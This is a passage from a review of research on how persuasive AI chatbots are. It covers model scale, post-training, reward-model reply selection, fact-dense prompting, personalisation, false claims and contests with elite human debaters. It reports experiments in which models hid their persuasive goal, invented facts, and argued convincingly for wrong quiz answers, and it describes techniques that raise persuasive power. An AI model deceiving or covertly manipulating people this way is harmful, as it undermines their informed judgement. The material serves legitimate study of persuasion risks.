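### Why larger models wrote better messages

To find out why size helped, the researchers measured each message's length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, and share of moral and emotional words. They also scored each message for "task completion", giving one point each for mostly correct spelling and grammar, staying on the issue, and arguing the assigned side. Two researchers scored a sample of 200 messages by hand, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-4 agreed with these scores 96 percent of the time, so they had it score the full set.

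Task completion was the only one of these features that significantly predicted a model's persuasiveness. Models that averaged 2 points or less out of 3 for task completion did not persuade people at all, and persuasiveness rose steeply as the average increased from 2.5 to 3. Larger models scored higher, and both commercial models had perfect scores.

The researchers then adjusted their main analysis for task completion, in effect comparing large and small models with the same task completion score. The effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant, while task completion still predicted persuasion. We would expect this pattern if task completion were a mediator, meaning that size affects persuasion through task completion.

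If size helps a model only by keeping its messages coherent and on topic, a model that always writes such messages has nothing more to gain from size. Similarly, if older children did better on a written arithmetic test only because they read the questions better, age would make no difference among children who read equally well, and a child who could already read every question would gain nothing more by growing older.

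This explanation would also make the average gain of 2.9 points misleading for capable models. Fourteen of the 22 open models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the smallest wrote messages that were off topic or incoherent. Much of the measured gain may come from going from failing at the task to doing it competently, and a model that is already competent cannot make that gain again.

In the preprint, the researchers wrote that task completion appeared to account for the advantage of larger models. In the published version, they call it only a potential mediator and advise readers to treat the conclusion as tentative. They did not assign task completion at random, so an unmeasured quality, such as the strength of a message's evidence, may have improved alongside it and made the messages more persuasive.

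A passable message and a brilliant one also both score 3 out of 3, so a model with a perfect score no longer fails at the task but may still have room to improve. A stronger test would compare only models with perfect scores, using enough readers to detect a difference of a point or two between the large and small ones.

### How far the result reaches

Each participant in the AI group read a single message of about 200 words from a model that knew nothing about them and could not answer their objections. The instructions only asked for a persuasive argument, and the researchers had not trained any of the models to persuade. They noted that a model with such training might exceed 12 points even if further increases in size made little difference. They also thought that larger models might have persuasive abilities that a 200-word message is too short to show.

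No model's messages did significantly better than the human-written ones, so the limit may lie in how far one short text can move a reader, whoever writes it. If so, a much better persuader could score about the same in this experiment and still do better in other settings. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that persuasion in conversation increased by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in model scale, and by 2026 AI systems had out-persuaded expert humans in text conversations.

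The participants were more liberal, more Democratic and more often female than Americans in general. If such people are easier to persuade, the experiment would overestimate the effect of every message, without necessarily changing the shape of the curve.

The experiment measured persuasion, and none of the scored features measured manipulation. The small gains from model size are therefore weak evidence about false urgency or guilt, particularly when these tactics work by responding to what a person has just said. But a small open model matched human writers after brief training on public data, so someone who wants to run an influence campaign doesn't need a large budget or a company's permission. Even if messages stopped becoming more persuasive, cheaper persuasion could still increase the total harm by increasing the number of attempts.

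### Successive generations of Claude

An earlier study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, published in April 2024, compared three generations of the company's models, separating the large ones (Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus) from the compact ones (Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku). In both groups, each new generation was more persuasive than the one before.

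The study had 3,832 participants and used arguments of about 250 words on 56 claims. Anthropic chose subjects on which few people have firm views, such as rules for emotional AI companions. Participants rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument and rated it again. Three people judged each argument. Claude 3 Opus was about as persuasive as the human writers, who competed for a bonus but were not experts in persuasion. As a check, Anthropic also showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and these barely changed their ratings.

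Anthropic described the result as a scaling trend, but it did not report the models' sizes, and the newer models may also have had better training data and post-training. Those improvements could have made them more persuasive even at the same size.

The results also fit a curve that flattens near human level. The older models were less persuasive than the human writers and the newest roughly matched them, but Anthropic had no later model to show whether the rise continued. Hackenburg and colleagues also found Claude 3 Opus about as persuasive as their human-written messages.

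For its comparison, Anthropic gave its models four kinds of instruction, and the one that let them invent facts and sources produced the most persuasive arguments overall. Because the models were lying on request, this is evidence of how well deception persuades, but it doesn't show how inclined models are to deceive unasked. Similarly, in the later conspiracy experiments, requiring accuracy made arguments for a conspiracy less persuasive.

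### When one AI tries to persuade another

Experiments on thousands of people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models instead. Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, a master's thesis at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared four Qwen 1.5 models this way, with 1.8, 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters. One model, playing an invented person, wrote an argument about a propaganda statement. Another model, playing someone else, answered five questions about the statement before and after reading the argument. Roy measured how far the answers shifted.

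Larger persuaders had little or no advantage. Against the smallest listener, the 14-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 1.8-billion one. The listener's size mattered far more. The 7-billion listener changed its answers the most, while the 14-billion listener hardly changed its own.

Roy's measure records the size of a shift but not its direction, so an argument that backfired would count as persuasive. Using models as the audience is a more serious problem, because a person has to give up an existing opinion, whereas a model's answers may change just because there is new text in its prompt or because its training has made it agreeable. Roy acknowledges that models have no genuine beliefs and that the findings need testing on people. Anthropic had also tried to score persuasiveness with models and found that the scores matched human judgements poorly.

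The result can depend heavily on which model plays the listener. Among the nine models in the thesis, the most easily persuaded shifted about six times as much as the most resistant. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), another test in which models stood in for people, found that larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were significantly more persuasive than smaller ones. Roy's results resemble those from the experiment on 26,000 people but add little support to them, because a similar method can give the opposite result.

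## Experiments with conversation: scale, post-training and prompting

In conversation, a model can find out which arguments matter to a person, answer objections and keep adding evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues followed their experiment on written messages with a much larger study of conversations, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025. Larger models were again more persuasive. But two versions of one OpenAI model, thought to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by more than the researchers would expect from 100 times more pretraining computation.

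### Three experiments with 19 models

Between December 2024 and May 2025, 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom took part in at least one of three experiments, giving 76,977 responses in total. The 19 models ranged from some small enough to run on a laptop to the most advanced at the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3. The models argued for 707 political positions, for example that Britain should cut its net carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more.

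The experiments followed the usual design. Participants rated their opinions before and after a text conversation, and a control group mostly chatted about non-political subjects. Participants also explained their initial view in writing. The average persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

The researchers instructed each model to win the participant over without revealing that goal, so the results show efficacy but not propensity.

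Conversations persuaded people more than written messages from the same model. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved people by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved readers by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. Much of this advantage may be temporary. When the researchers resurveyed participants from the first experiment a month later, 3.2 points of the conversation's effect remained, compared with 3.0 points of the message's.

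### What ten times the computation buys

The researchers measured model scale by the computation used in pretraining. To separate the effect of scale from that of post-training, they gave ten open models the same training in ordinary conversation, using 100,000 example dialogues. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, moved people by 1.2 points, and the largest, with 405 billion, moved them by 8.7.

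Among these ten models, persuasion rose by 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in computation (95 percent interval 1.42 to 2.25). Across all the models without persuasion training, including those that companies had post-trained in their own ways, it rose by 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13). Neither figure is directly comparable to the 2.9 points found for single messages, because that was the gain per tenfold increase in parameters rather than computation.

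Scale improves persuasion slowly, by 1.59 points per order of magnitude of computation. The average persuasive effect across the conditions the researchers compared was 9.4 points. To double that through scale alone, a developer would need almost six orders of magnitude more computation (9.4 / 1.59 ≈ 5.9), or nearly a million times as much. Given the uncertainty in the 1.59-point estimate, the answer could be anywhere from about four to nine orders of magnitude. The researchers estimate that Grok-3 used about 180 times as much computation as GPT-3.5.

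Even this calculation assumes that the line stays straight. The researchers found that a flexible curve did not fit significantly better than a straight line, but results from the ten uniformly trained models suggest a slowdown. For each tenfold increase in computation, the effect rose by about 3 points between the Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and by about 1.4 points between that 7-billion model and the 405-billion Llama model.

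Among models that companies had post-trained themselves, the estimated gain was only 0.32 points per tenfold increase in computation, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The interval includes both zero and the overall figure of 1.59, so scale may still have helped these models. Differences in post-training could easily have hidden its effect. In the second experiment, GPT-3.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o each moved people by about 8.5 points, although GPT-4o had probably used around 15 times as much computation.

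### Two versions of the same model

The third experiment compared that version of GPT-4o with one from March 2025. The older version moved people by 8.6 points and the newer one by 11.8, more than two models that were probably much larger, GPT-4.5 (10.5 points) and Grok-3 (9.1). When the researchers included conversations in which the two versions had extra help with persuasion, the gap between them was 3.50 points. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computation, that gap is equivalent to 2.2 such increases, or about 160 times as much computation.

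OpenAI keeps its training methods secret, so the researchers could only infer that post-training explained the gap, and they could not tell which change was responsible. OpenAI may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive. If the improvement was a side effect of other training, a routine update could make a popular chatbot considerably more persuasive without anyone intending it.

### Training a model to persuade

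The researchers also tried two forms of post-training meant to make models more persuasive. The simpler one, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model further on chosen examples so that it learns to imitate them.

To choose the training examples, the researchers dropped conversations by the weaker models in the first experiment. They then used each remaining participant's starting opinion, age, politics and other details to predict that person's final opinion. The quarter of conversations in which people's opinions moved furthest beyond the prediction supplied 9,270 training dialogues.

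Imitating these dialogues raised persuasion by only 0.26 points, which could be chance. One possible reason for the small gain is that people differ in how readily they change their minds, in ways a questionnaire doesn't measure. Many of the chosen dialogues may therefore have succeeded because the listener was unusually open-minded rather than because the argument was unusually good.

The second method used a reward model, which is a separate model trained to score replies:

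1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment and cut each one off at successive turns, producing many partial conversations.
2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole would turn out to be. It also practised predicting the participant's next reply and ratings of the conversation, which helped to stop it from learning accidental patterns in the data.
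3. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted several replies at every turn, 12 in the second experiment and 20 in the third.
4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

This leaves the persuader unchanged. It is like a politician drafting a dozen answers to each question and letting an adviser who has studied thousands of debates pick one.

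The reward model added 2.3 points to the average effect of two open Llama models, which was 7.3 points without it. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 5.9 to 9.0 points, a gain of 51 percent. That brought it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.6 in the same experiment. The 405-billion-parameter model improved from 7.6 to 9.8.

Beckwith, in *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, a news summary from the publisher of *Science*, concludes that even small open models can rival the largest ones once post-trained. But the small model relied on a large one to choose its replies, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained as a reward model through OpenAI's service. Anyone who wanted to avoid relying on a company would need an open reward model and tens of thousands of conversations with opinions measured before and after.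 The researchers did not test such a system.

For the companies' own models, the reward model added only 0.6 points on average to an effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less to choose between. In the experiments, all the candidate replies in a conversation followed the same strategy, so the gain might be larger if their strategies differed.

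### Telling a model how to persuade

Changing a model's instructions is much cheaper than training it. In every experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each persuading model one of eight sets of instructions. One set only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, while the other seven described strategies from research on political persuasion.

| Instructions | Change in effect, all experiments | Change in effect, third experiment | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
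|---|---|---|---|
| Present facts and evidence | +2.3 | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.4 | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Use techniques from parliamentary debate | +1.3 | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | 0.0 | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | 0.0 | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Appeal to the listener's moral values | −0.8 | −1.8 | 2.1 |
| Draw out the listener's views first | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2.4 |
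| Plain instructions | (baseline) | (baseline) | 4.3 |

The instructions to present facts worked best. Models with these instructions had to give evidence the participant was unlikely to know, cite particular studies and experts, and make a logical case rather than an emotional one. They moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain version, a gain of 27 percent.

Listening first was the least effective strategy, although human canvassers have used it successfully. The researchers caution that it may work better for human persuaders than for AI systems, perhaps because people find an AI less empathetic. None of the strategies called for guilt trips or invented deadlines, so the results don't show whether that kind of manipulation works.

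### Personalisation

Many people worry that AI systems will use personal data to find the argument that works best on each individual. The researchers tested this in three ways. They gave some models the participant's view and reasons before the conversation, fine-tuned models on dialogues that included personal details such as age, education and party, and gave the same kinds of detail to the reward model.

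Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. But it was compared with ordinary conversation, in which the model could already respond to what the participant said. Knowing someone's age and party in advance may add little once that person has started explaining their objections.

A small average effect could also hide a large effect on a few people. This would happen if a model targeted only vulnerable users, as the therapy chatbot did in the experiments with simulated users. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that people mostly respond to the same political arguments, but that might not hold for fraud or for people in a mental health crisis.

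### How much the number of claims explains

The researchers looked for what the persuasive models and instructions had in common. Their best candidate was information density, the number of fact-checkable claims (such as "rents rose by 9 percent last year") that a persuader makes in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims in about 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

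Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the explainable variation in persuasive effect between all conditions, and for 75 percent among the companies' own models. These percentages describe differences between conditions, such as one model with one set of instructions compared with another, not differences between individual people.

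The March 2025 version of GPT-4o fits this explanation well. It made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to present facts, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Its lead over the older version was also greatest under those instructions. Participants reported learning more in the conditions that persuaded them more, so the pattern does not depend on the automated count.

The number of claims explains other results less well. In the third experiment, models that tried to show that other people agreed made almost three times as many claims as models with plain instructions, but were slightly less persuasive. When neither model had instructions to present facts, Grok-3 made about ten more claims per conversation than the older GPT-4o but was not significantly more persuasive. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. At 0.30 points each, those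 claims would account for about 0.35 points of its 2.3-point gain.

The content and timing of the claims probably matter as well as their number. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but not the number of claims. Instructions to present facts also change the tone and structure of a model's replies, which could produce part of the gain. Hackenburg and colleagues nevertheless suggest that AI systems could surpass elite human persuaders because they can produce so much information so quickly. A later contest with human experts tested this idea by limiting the AI's speed.

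### More persuasion, less accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web access rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81 percent did. The model's ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of the human fact-checkers.

Most of the changes that increased persuasion reduced accuracy. About 76 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 89 percent of the older version's. When the newer version was told to present facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Because it also made far more claims when told to present facts, this works out to roughly ten inaccurate claims per conversation rather than two.

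The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning on successful dialogues, which had hardly affected persuasion, raised accuracy by 4.9 points. Larger models made more accurate claims when their post-training was the same, but the companies' models did not follow that pattern. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5 was accurate 70 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for GPT-3.5. GPT-4.5's accuracy was about the same as that of the uniformly trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

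The researchers also estimated what a persuader could achieve by combining the best model, instructions, training and personalisation. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, then measured their actual effect. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and those who had initially disagreed by 26.1. The conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which about seven (30 percent) were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, of which about one (16 percent) was inaccurate, in the average condition.

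### Whether the false claims did the persuading

Models might have become more persuasive because they said more false things, or the extra falsehoods might have been a side effect of making more claims. To help tell these apart, the researchers told the 405-billion-parameter Llama model to use fabricated information in some conversations. Its persuasive effect in those conversations was 0.7 points lower than when it was told, as usual, to present facts, a difference that could be due to chance.

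This is a weak test, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The result suggests that giving a model permission to invent things does not make it much more persuasive, but it does not show how persuasive a model would be if it lied more often or more skilfully.

A comparison across all conditions gives firmer support. After the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive in any of the three experiments. In the third, each additional accurate claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points, while each additional inaccurate claim was associated with almost no increase.

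The evidence so far therefore suggests that inaccuracy was mostly a by-product. Models instructed to present facts were told to give specific evidence that listeners had probably never heard, and a model may make more mistakes with obscure facts than with familiar ones.

In the earlier experiments on conspiracy theories, by contrast, requiring a model to be accurate reduced its power to promote a theory by about two-thirds. The subject may explain the difference. People can argue honestly for or against a higher tax, so a persuader has plenty of true material for either side. Most of the conspiracy theories were false, so someone arguing for them soon runs out of true things to say. Being free to lie probably helps a persuader most when the facts are against them, as they usually are in fraud.

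These findings weaken the claim that improvements in persuasion carry over to manipulation, since much of the gain seems to have come from supplying more facts. But the number of false claims rose along with persuasion, which suggests that a more persuasive model could mislead people more often even if it were no more inclined to deceive them.

Making a large number of claims might itself weaken a person's scrutiny. At 25 claims in nine minutes, a listener hears a new one about every 22 seconds and cannot check them all. This is closer to rational persuasion if people change their minds because they learned something, and closer to manipulation if they give up because they cannot answer so many points. Participants' reports of learning a lot don't settle which happened, because someone who accepts a false claim may also feel well informed.

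### Differences between developers

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Their two experiments had 19,145 American participants and covered proposals to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and to let illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. They measured the change in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, rather than the change in average ratings.

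In the first experiment, in August 2025, chatbots raised support for the immigration proposal by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, they lowered support by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement the researchers had tested in an earlier study. But a conversation could last eight minutes, while a video lasted less than one, so the extra time may explain part of the chatbots' advantage.

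The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models on people who disagreed with the position the chatbot defended. Some chatbots were simply told to persuade, while others were told to present facts, with the same instructions that had worked best in the *Science* study.

| Model | Overall effect | Plain instructions | Instructions to present facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
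| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude was the most persuasive overall and Grok the least. The overall figures are imprecise because the effects varied widely between issues and sides, but the order was the same on the minimum wage alone, where Claude moved 16.7 percent of people and Grok 10.7 percent. With plain instructions, however, GPT-5 did better than Claude, so which model is most persuasive depends on how it is instructed.

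The instructions to present facts nearly halved GPT-5's effect and had also weakened its predecessor, GPT-4.1, in the first experiment. Yet in the *Science* study they had been especially effective with two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o. Filling a conversation with facts therefore does not reliably work for every model. The reason for the different results is unclear, because the two studies differed in country, issues and measure of opinion as well as in models.

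To look for other explanations, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Citing named sources and numbers was almost unrelated to how much people changed their views. People changed their views most in conversations where the chatbot suggested practical steps, such as signing a petition or calling a representative, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under plain instructions. But the suggestions may not have caused the change, because a chatbot may wait to suggest a petition until the person is already starting to agree.

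Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their experiments support this only indirectly, because they did not test older and newer models side by side. Both experiments included Grok 4, whose effect on the immigration question was 18.8 points in the first and 12.0 in the second. The model had not changed, so the difference must come from the participants, the positions or chance. A difference of that size could easily hide a real improvement between generations or be mistaken for one. Differences between companies' models within a single experiment are better evidence, and they again show that leading models can differ considerably in persuasiveness.

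### Progress without larger models

Dividing the other gains in the *Science* study by 1.59 shows how much extra computation would have had the same effect, if the average relation with scale held.

| Change | Gain in points | Equivalent increase in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 160 times |
| Reward model, open models | 2.3 | 29 times |
| Instructions to present facts | 2.3 | 28 times |
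| Reward model, companies' own models | 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| Personalisation | 0.4 | 1.9 times |
| Most persuasive combination, compared with average | 6.5 | 12,000 times |

Small returns to size are therefore a poor reason to expect persuasion to stop improving. GPT-4o's persuasive effect grew by more than a third in less than eight months, an increase that someone forecasting from computation alone in 2024 would not have expected.

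Gains from post-training might also shrink. The reward model helped the companies' models much less than the open ones, and developers can make a model present more evidence only until people stop reading it. The *Science* study compared only a few post-training methods and two versions of one model, so there is no trend line for post-training like the one for scale. Forecasts based only on planned computing power will therefore miss much of what determines persuasiveness, and the results of a safety test on one version may not apply to the next, even if both have the same name.

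## Contests between AI and expert human persuaders

If a chatbot shifts people's opinions by 10 points in nine minutes, a well-informed person might be able to do the same in the same chat window. To find out, researchers have to give people the same task. Up to early 2025, AI and humans performed about equally in such comparisons. Between October 2025 and May 2026, AI systems clearly beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Their lead over the debaters disappeared when researchers made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as a person does.

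### Rough parity until 2025

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled the results of earlier comparisons. They searched five databases for work published up to May 2025 and screened 112 papers. Only seven compared AI and human persuaders directly and reported enough detail to be included. Together they had 17,422 participants and provided 12 comparisons. On average, the AI systems were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so neither side had a detectable advantage.

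The average was near zero, but about three-quarters of the variation between the 12 comparisons reflected real differences rather than chance, so AI systems did better in some settings and worse in others. Many of the comparisons also tested weaker forms of AI persuasion. Five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, seven used a single written message, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two measured only how effective readers thought a message was.

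Humans were slightly more persuasive than AI in the earliest studies, but adding those from 2024 and 2025 brought the average difference to zero. Better models could explain this, but the later studies were also more likely to use conversations. Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate the effects of model, format and topic in one analysis. AI did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages, as one would expect, but the GPT-3 generation also did better than the GPT-4 generation. The analysis estimated five differences from 12 data points, so such results could easily be due to chance. The meta-analysis is therefore a fair summary of the evidence as of early 2025, but it provides little evidence of how fast AI systems were improving.

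### Paid amateurs in a quiz

One of the seven studies offered its human persuaders a bonus for succeeding. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some took it alone. The rest chatted about each question with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, chosen at random. Human persuaders earned their bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for, and quiz takers earned a bonus for correct answers. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful.

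They chose Claude's answer 67.5 percent of the time and the human persuader's answer 59.9 percent of the time. Because the questions had correct answers, the study also shows how well each persuader deceived people:

| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the truth | Correct answers when it argued for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| None (quiz taken alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
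| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude's false arguments lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15.1 points, almost twice the 7.8-point drop caused by people's false arguments. Its advantage over amateurs was at least as large when it lied as when it told the truth. This is some of the most direct evidence that an AI system's lead in persuasion can extend to deception, although Claude was instructed to lie and only a small bonus was at stake.

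A second experiment used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model. People accepted wrong answers 34.7 percent of the time when DeepSeek argued for them and 28.2 percent when humans did, a significant difference. Overall, DeepSeek did not do significantly better than the human persuaders. The human figures came from the first experiment, so people were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human.

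Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank as the quiz went on. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. Nearly all the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. When quiz takers stayed at least 80 percent confident of the right answer after Claude argued against it, they followed Claude less often afterwards (60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent), but human persuaders did not lose trust in this way.

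People learned to discount an unreliable adviser, as they did in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. But this adviser misled them on about half of the questions, and rarer deception would be harder to notice.

Liu and colleagues examined why Claude was more convincing. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and used more words that express complete certainty, such as "totally". Using more of these words was associated with greater success, but DeepSeek used them even more often and persuaded less, so a confident tone can't be the whole explanation.

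### Finding stronger human opponents

The persuaders in the quiz could win money but had no particular talent or training. For the British policy experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to find the best human persuaders they could and give them strong incentives to win. They released the results in June 2026 and revised them in November. The paper's four experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of the experiments are about political attitudes, and the fourth is about donations to charity.

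Random members of the public provided a baseline. To find the most persuasive amateurs, the researchers held a three-week, four-round knockout tournament among 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI systems. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. The debaters voted on which ten policy positions everyone would argue for, choosing those they thought they could defend most persuasively. The researchers paid them to research these positions.

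The 19 professional canvassers in the study came from a British firm. Canvassers raise money or support by talking to strangers, and these had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Hourly pay | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
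| Selected laypeople | 87 | Tournament, then issues four days in advance | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Three weeks' notice, about 8 hours of paid research | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | As above, plus about 8 hours of coaching | £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. The selected laypeople and the debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which grew with their success relative to the AI systems. The AI systems had instructions to present facts and evidence, the approach that had worked best in the earlier *Science* study. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

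The AI systems moved people by about 13.9 points in the first two experiments combined, and by closer to 13 in some of the other comparisons. Their lead over each human group was well beyond what chance could explain. They were ahead on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

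Training and selection affected how persuasive people were. The debaters were almost twice as persuasive as random members of the public, and amateurs selected through the tournament did nearly as well as the debaters. The experienced canvassers did slightly worse than these amateurs. Their usual work relies on being seen and heard, which text chat doesn't allow.

### Whether any individual could match the AI

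A group average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because the coached debaters had one from before their coaching and one from after. None was higher than the average for the AI systems. The highest, 9.9 points, was for a coached debater.

Each person had held only a modest number of conversations, so the method pulled unusual scores towards the group's average to allow for luck. This could understate an exceptional persuader's skill. When the researchers removed the adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI average. If everyone had been as good as the AI systems, chance would have produced about 16 such results.

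The AI systems were about 40 percent more persuasive than the best human estimate, which meets Tadepalli's threshold for superhuman persuasion. But more than half of the people who initially disagreed with the AI systems' position still did not support it afterwards, which is far from the irresistible persuasion that some forecasts suggest.

### Which models did best

The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. They describe Opus 4.6 as consistently the most persuasive. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, ranks both Claude models ahead of the other four in his newsletter, *Import AI 462*.

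Newer models did not always do better. The newer Claude model was the best of the six, but the older one outperformed GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, both released after it. Claude's lead is consistent with the comparison by Chen and colleagues.

These models cannot all have faced the same participants, because some did not exist when the first experiment began in October 2025. Their ranking is therefore less reliable than one from a direct comparison. The results varied little between experiments even though the set of models changed, so persuasiveness probably did not rise steeply over those seven months. A rise of a point or so would be hard to detect.

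Better models probably explain part of the shift from parity in the meta-analysis to a clear AI lead in 2026. But the newer contests also used longer conversations and instructions that researchers had already found to be effective. Nobody can say how much of the change came from the models without running the older ones under the same conditions.

### Coaching the debaters

Board game players have improved by studying programs that beat them. To see whether persuaders could do the same, the researchers invited the debaters back, and 43 came. Over two four-hour sessions, they used a tool that let them talk to the AI system that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how persuasive each of their earlier conversations had been, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

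After eight hours of study with extensive feedback, the debaters wrote messages that were 19 percent longer and made about 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance (the interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5). Such a small gain suggests that people are unlikely to catch up just by watching AI systems at work, though months of practice might do more.

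### Slowing the AI down

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. Over a conversation, an AI system wrote roughly 1,900 words, several times what a debater could type.

To test whether this difference explained the result, Hackenburg and colleagues added a slowed version of the AI to the second experiment. It waited about 92 seconds before each reply and aimed for replies averaging 51 words. Models follow length instructions only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target each day, asking for shorter replies if the average so far was too long.

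The slowed AI and the coached debaters tied, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The AI at full speed beat the slowed version by 4.2 points, although people talked to both for about the same number of turns. Its advantage therefore came from how much it could write in the time available, and there is no sign that it argued better per word than the best people.

Participants' ratings suggest that the slowed AI lacked information most of all. Ratings for the strength of its arguments and for how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings for how well it understood people and how enjoyable it was fell by about half as much, and people found it more human.

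The number of checkable claims fell as well, from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for it, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between humans and AI. Each doubling in the number of claims went with about the same gain in persuasive effect. This matters for predicting what faster or more knowledgeable systems could do.

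However, the number of claims can't explain everything. Judging by the figures for coaching, the debaters went from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6. The slowed AI made 12 but only tied with them. Going from 37 claims to 12 had reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each halving. At that rate, the slowed AI should have beaten the coached debaters by about 3.6 points, which is outside the interval for the difference between them. Each of the debaters' claims was apparently more persuasive, perhaps because they chose their points better. Alternatively, short replies may have hurt the AI in ways other than leaving out facts, because the researchers reduced its speed, length and number of claims all at once.

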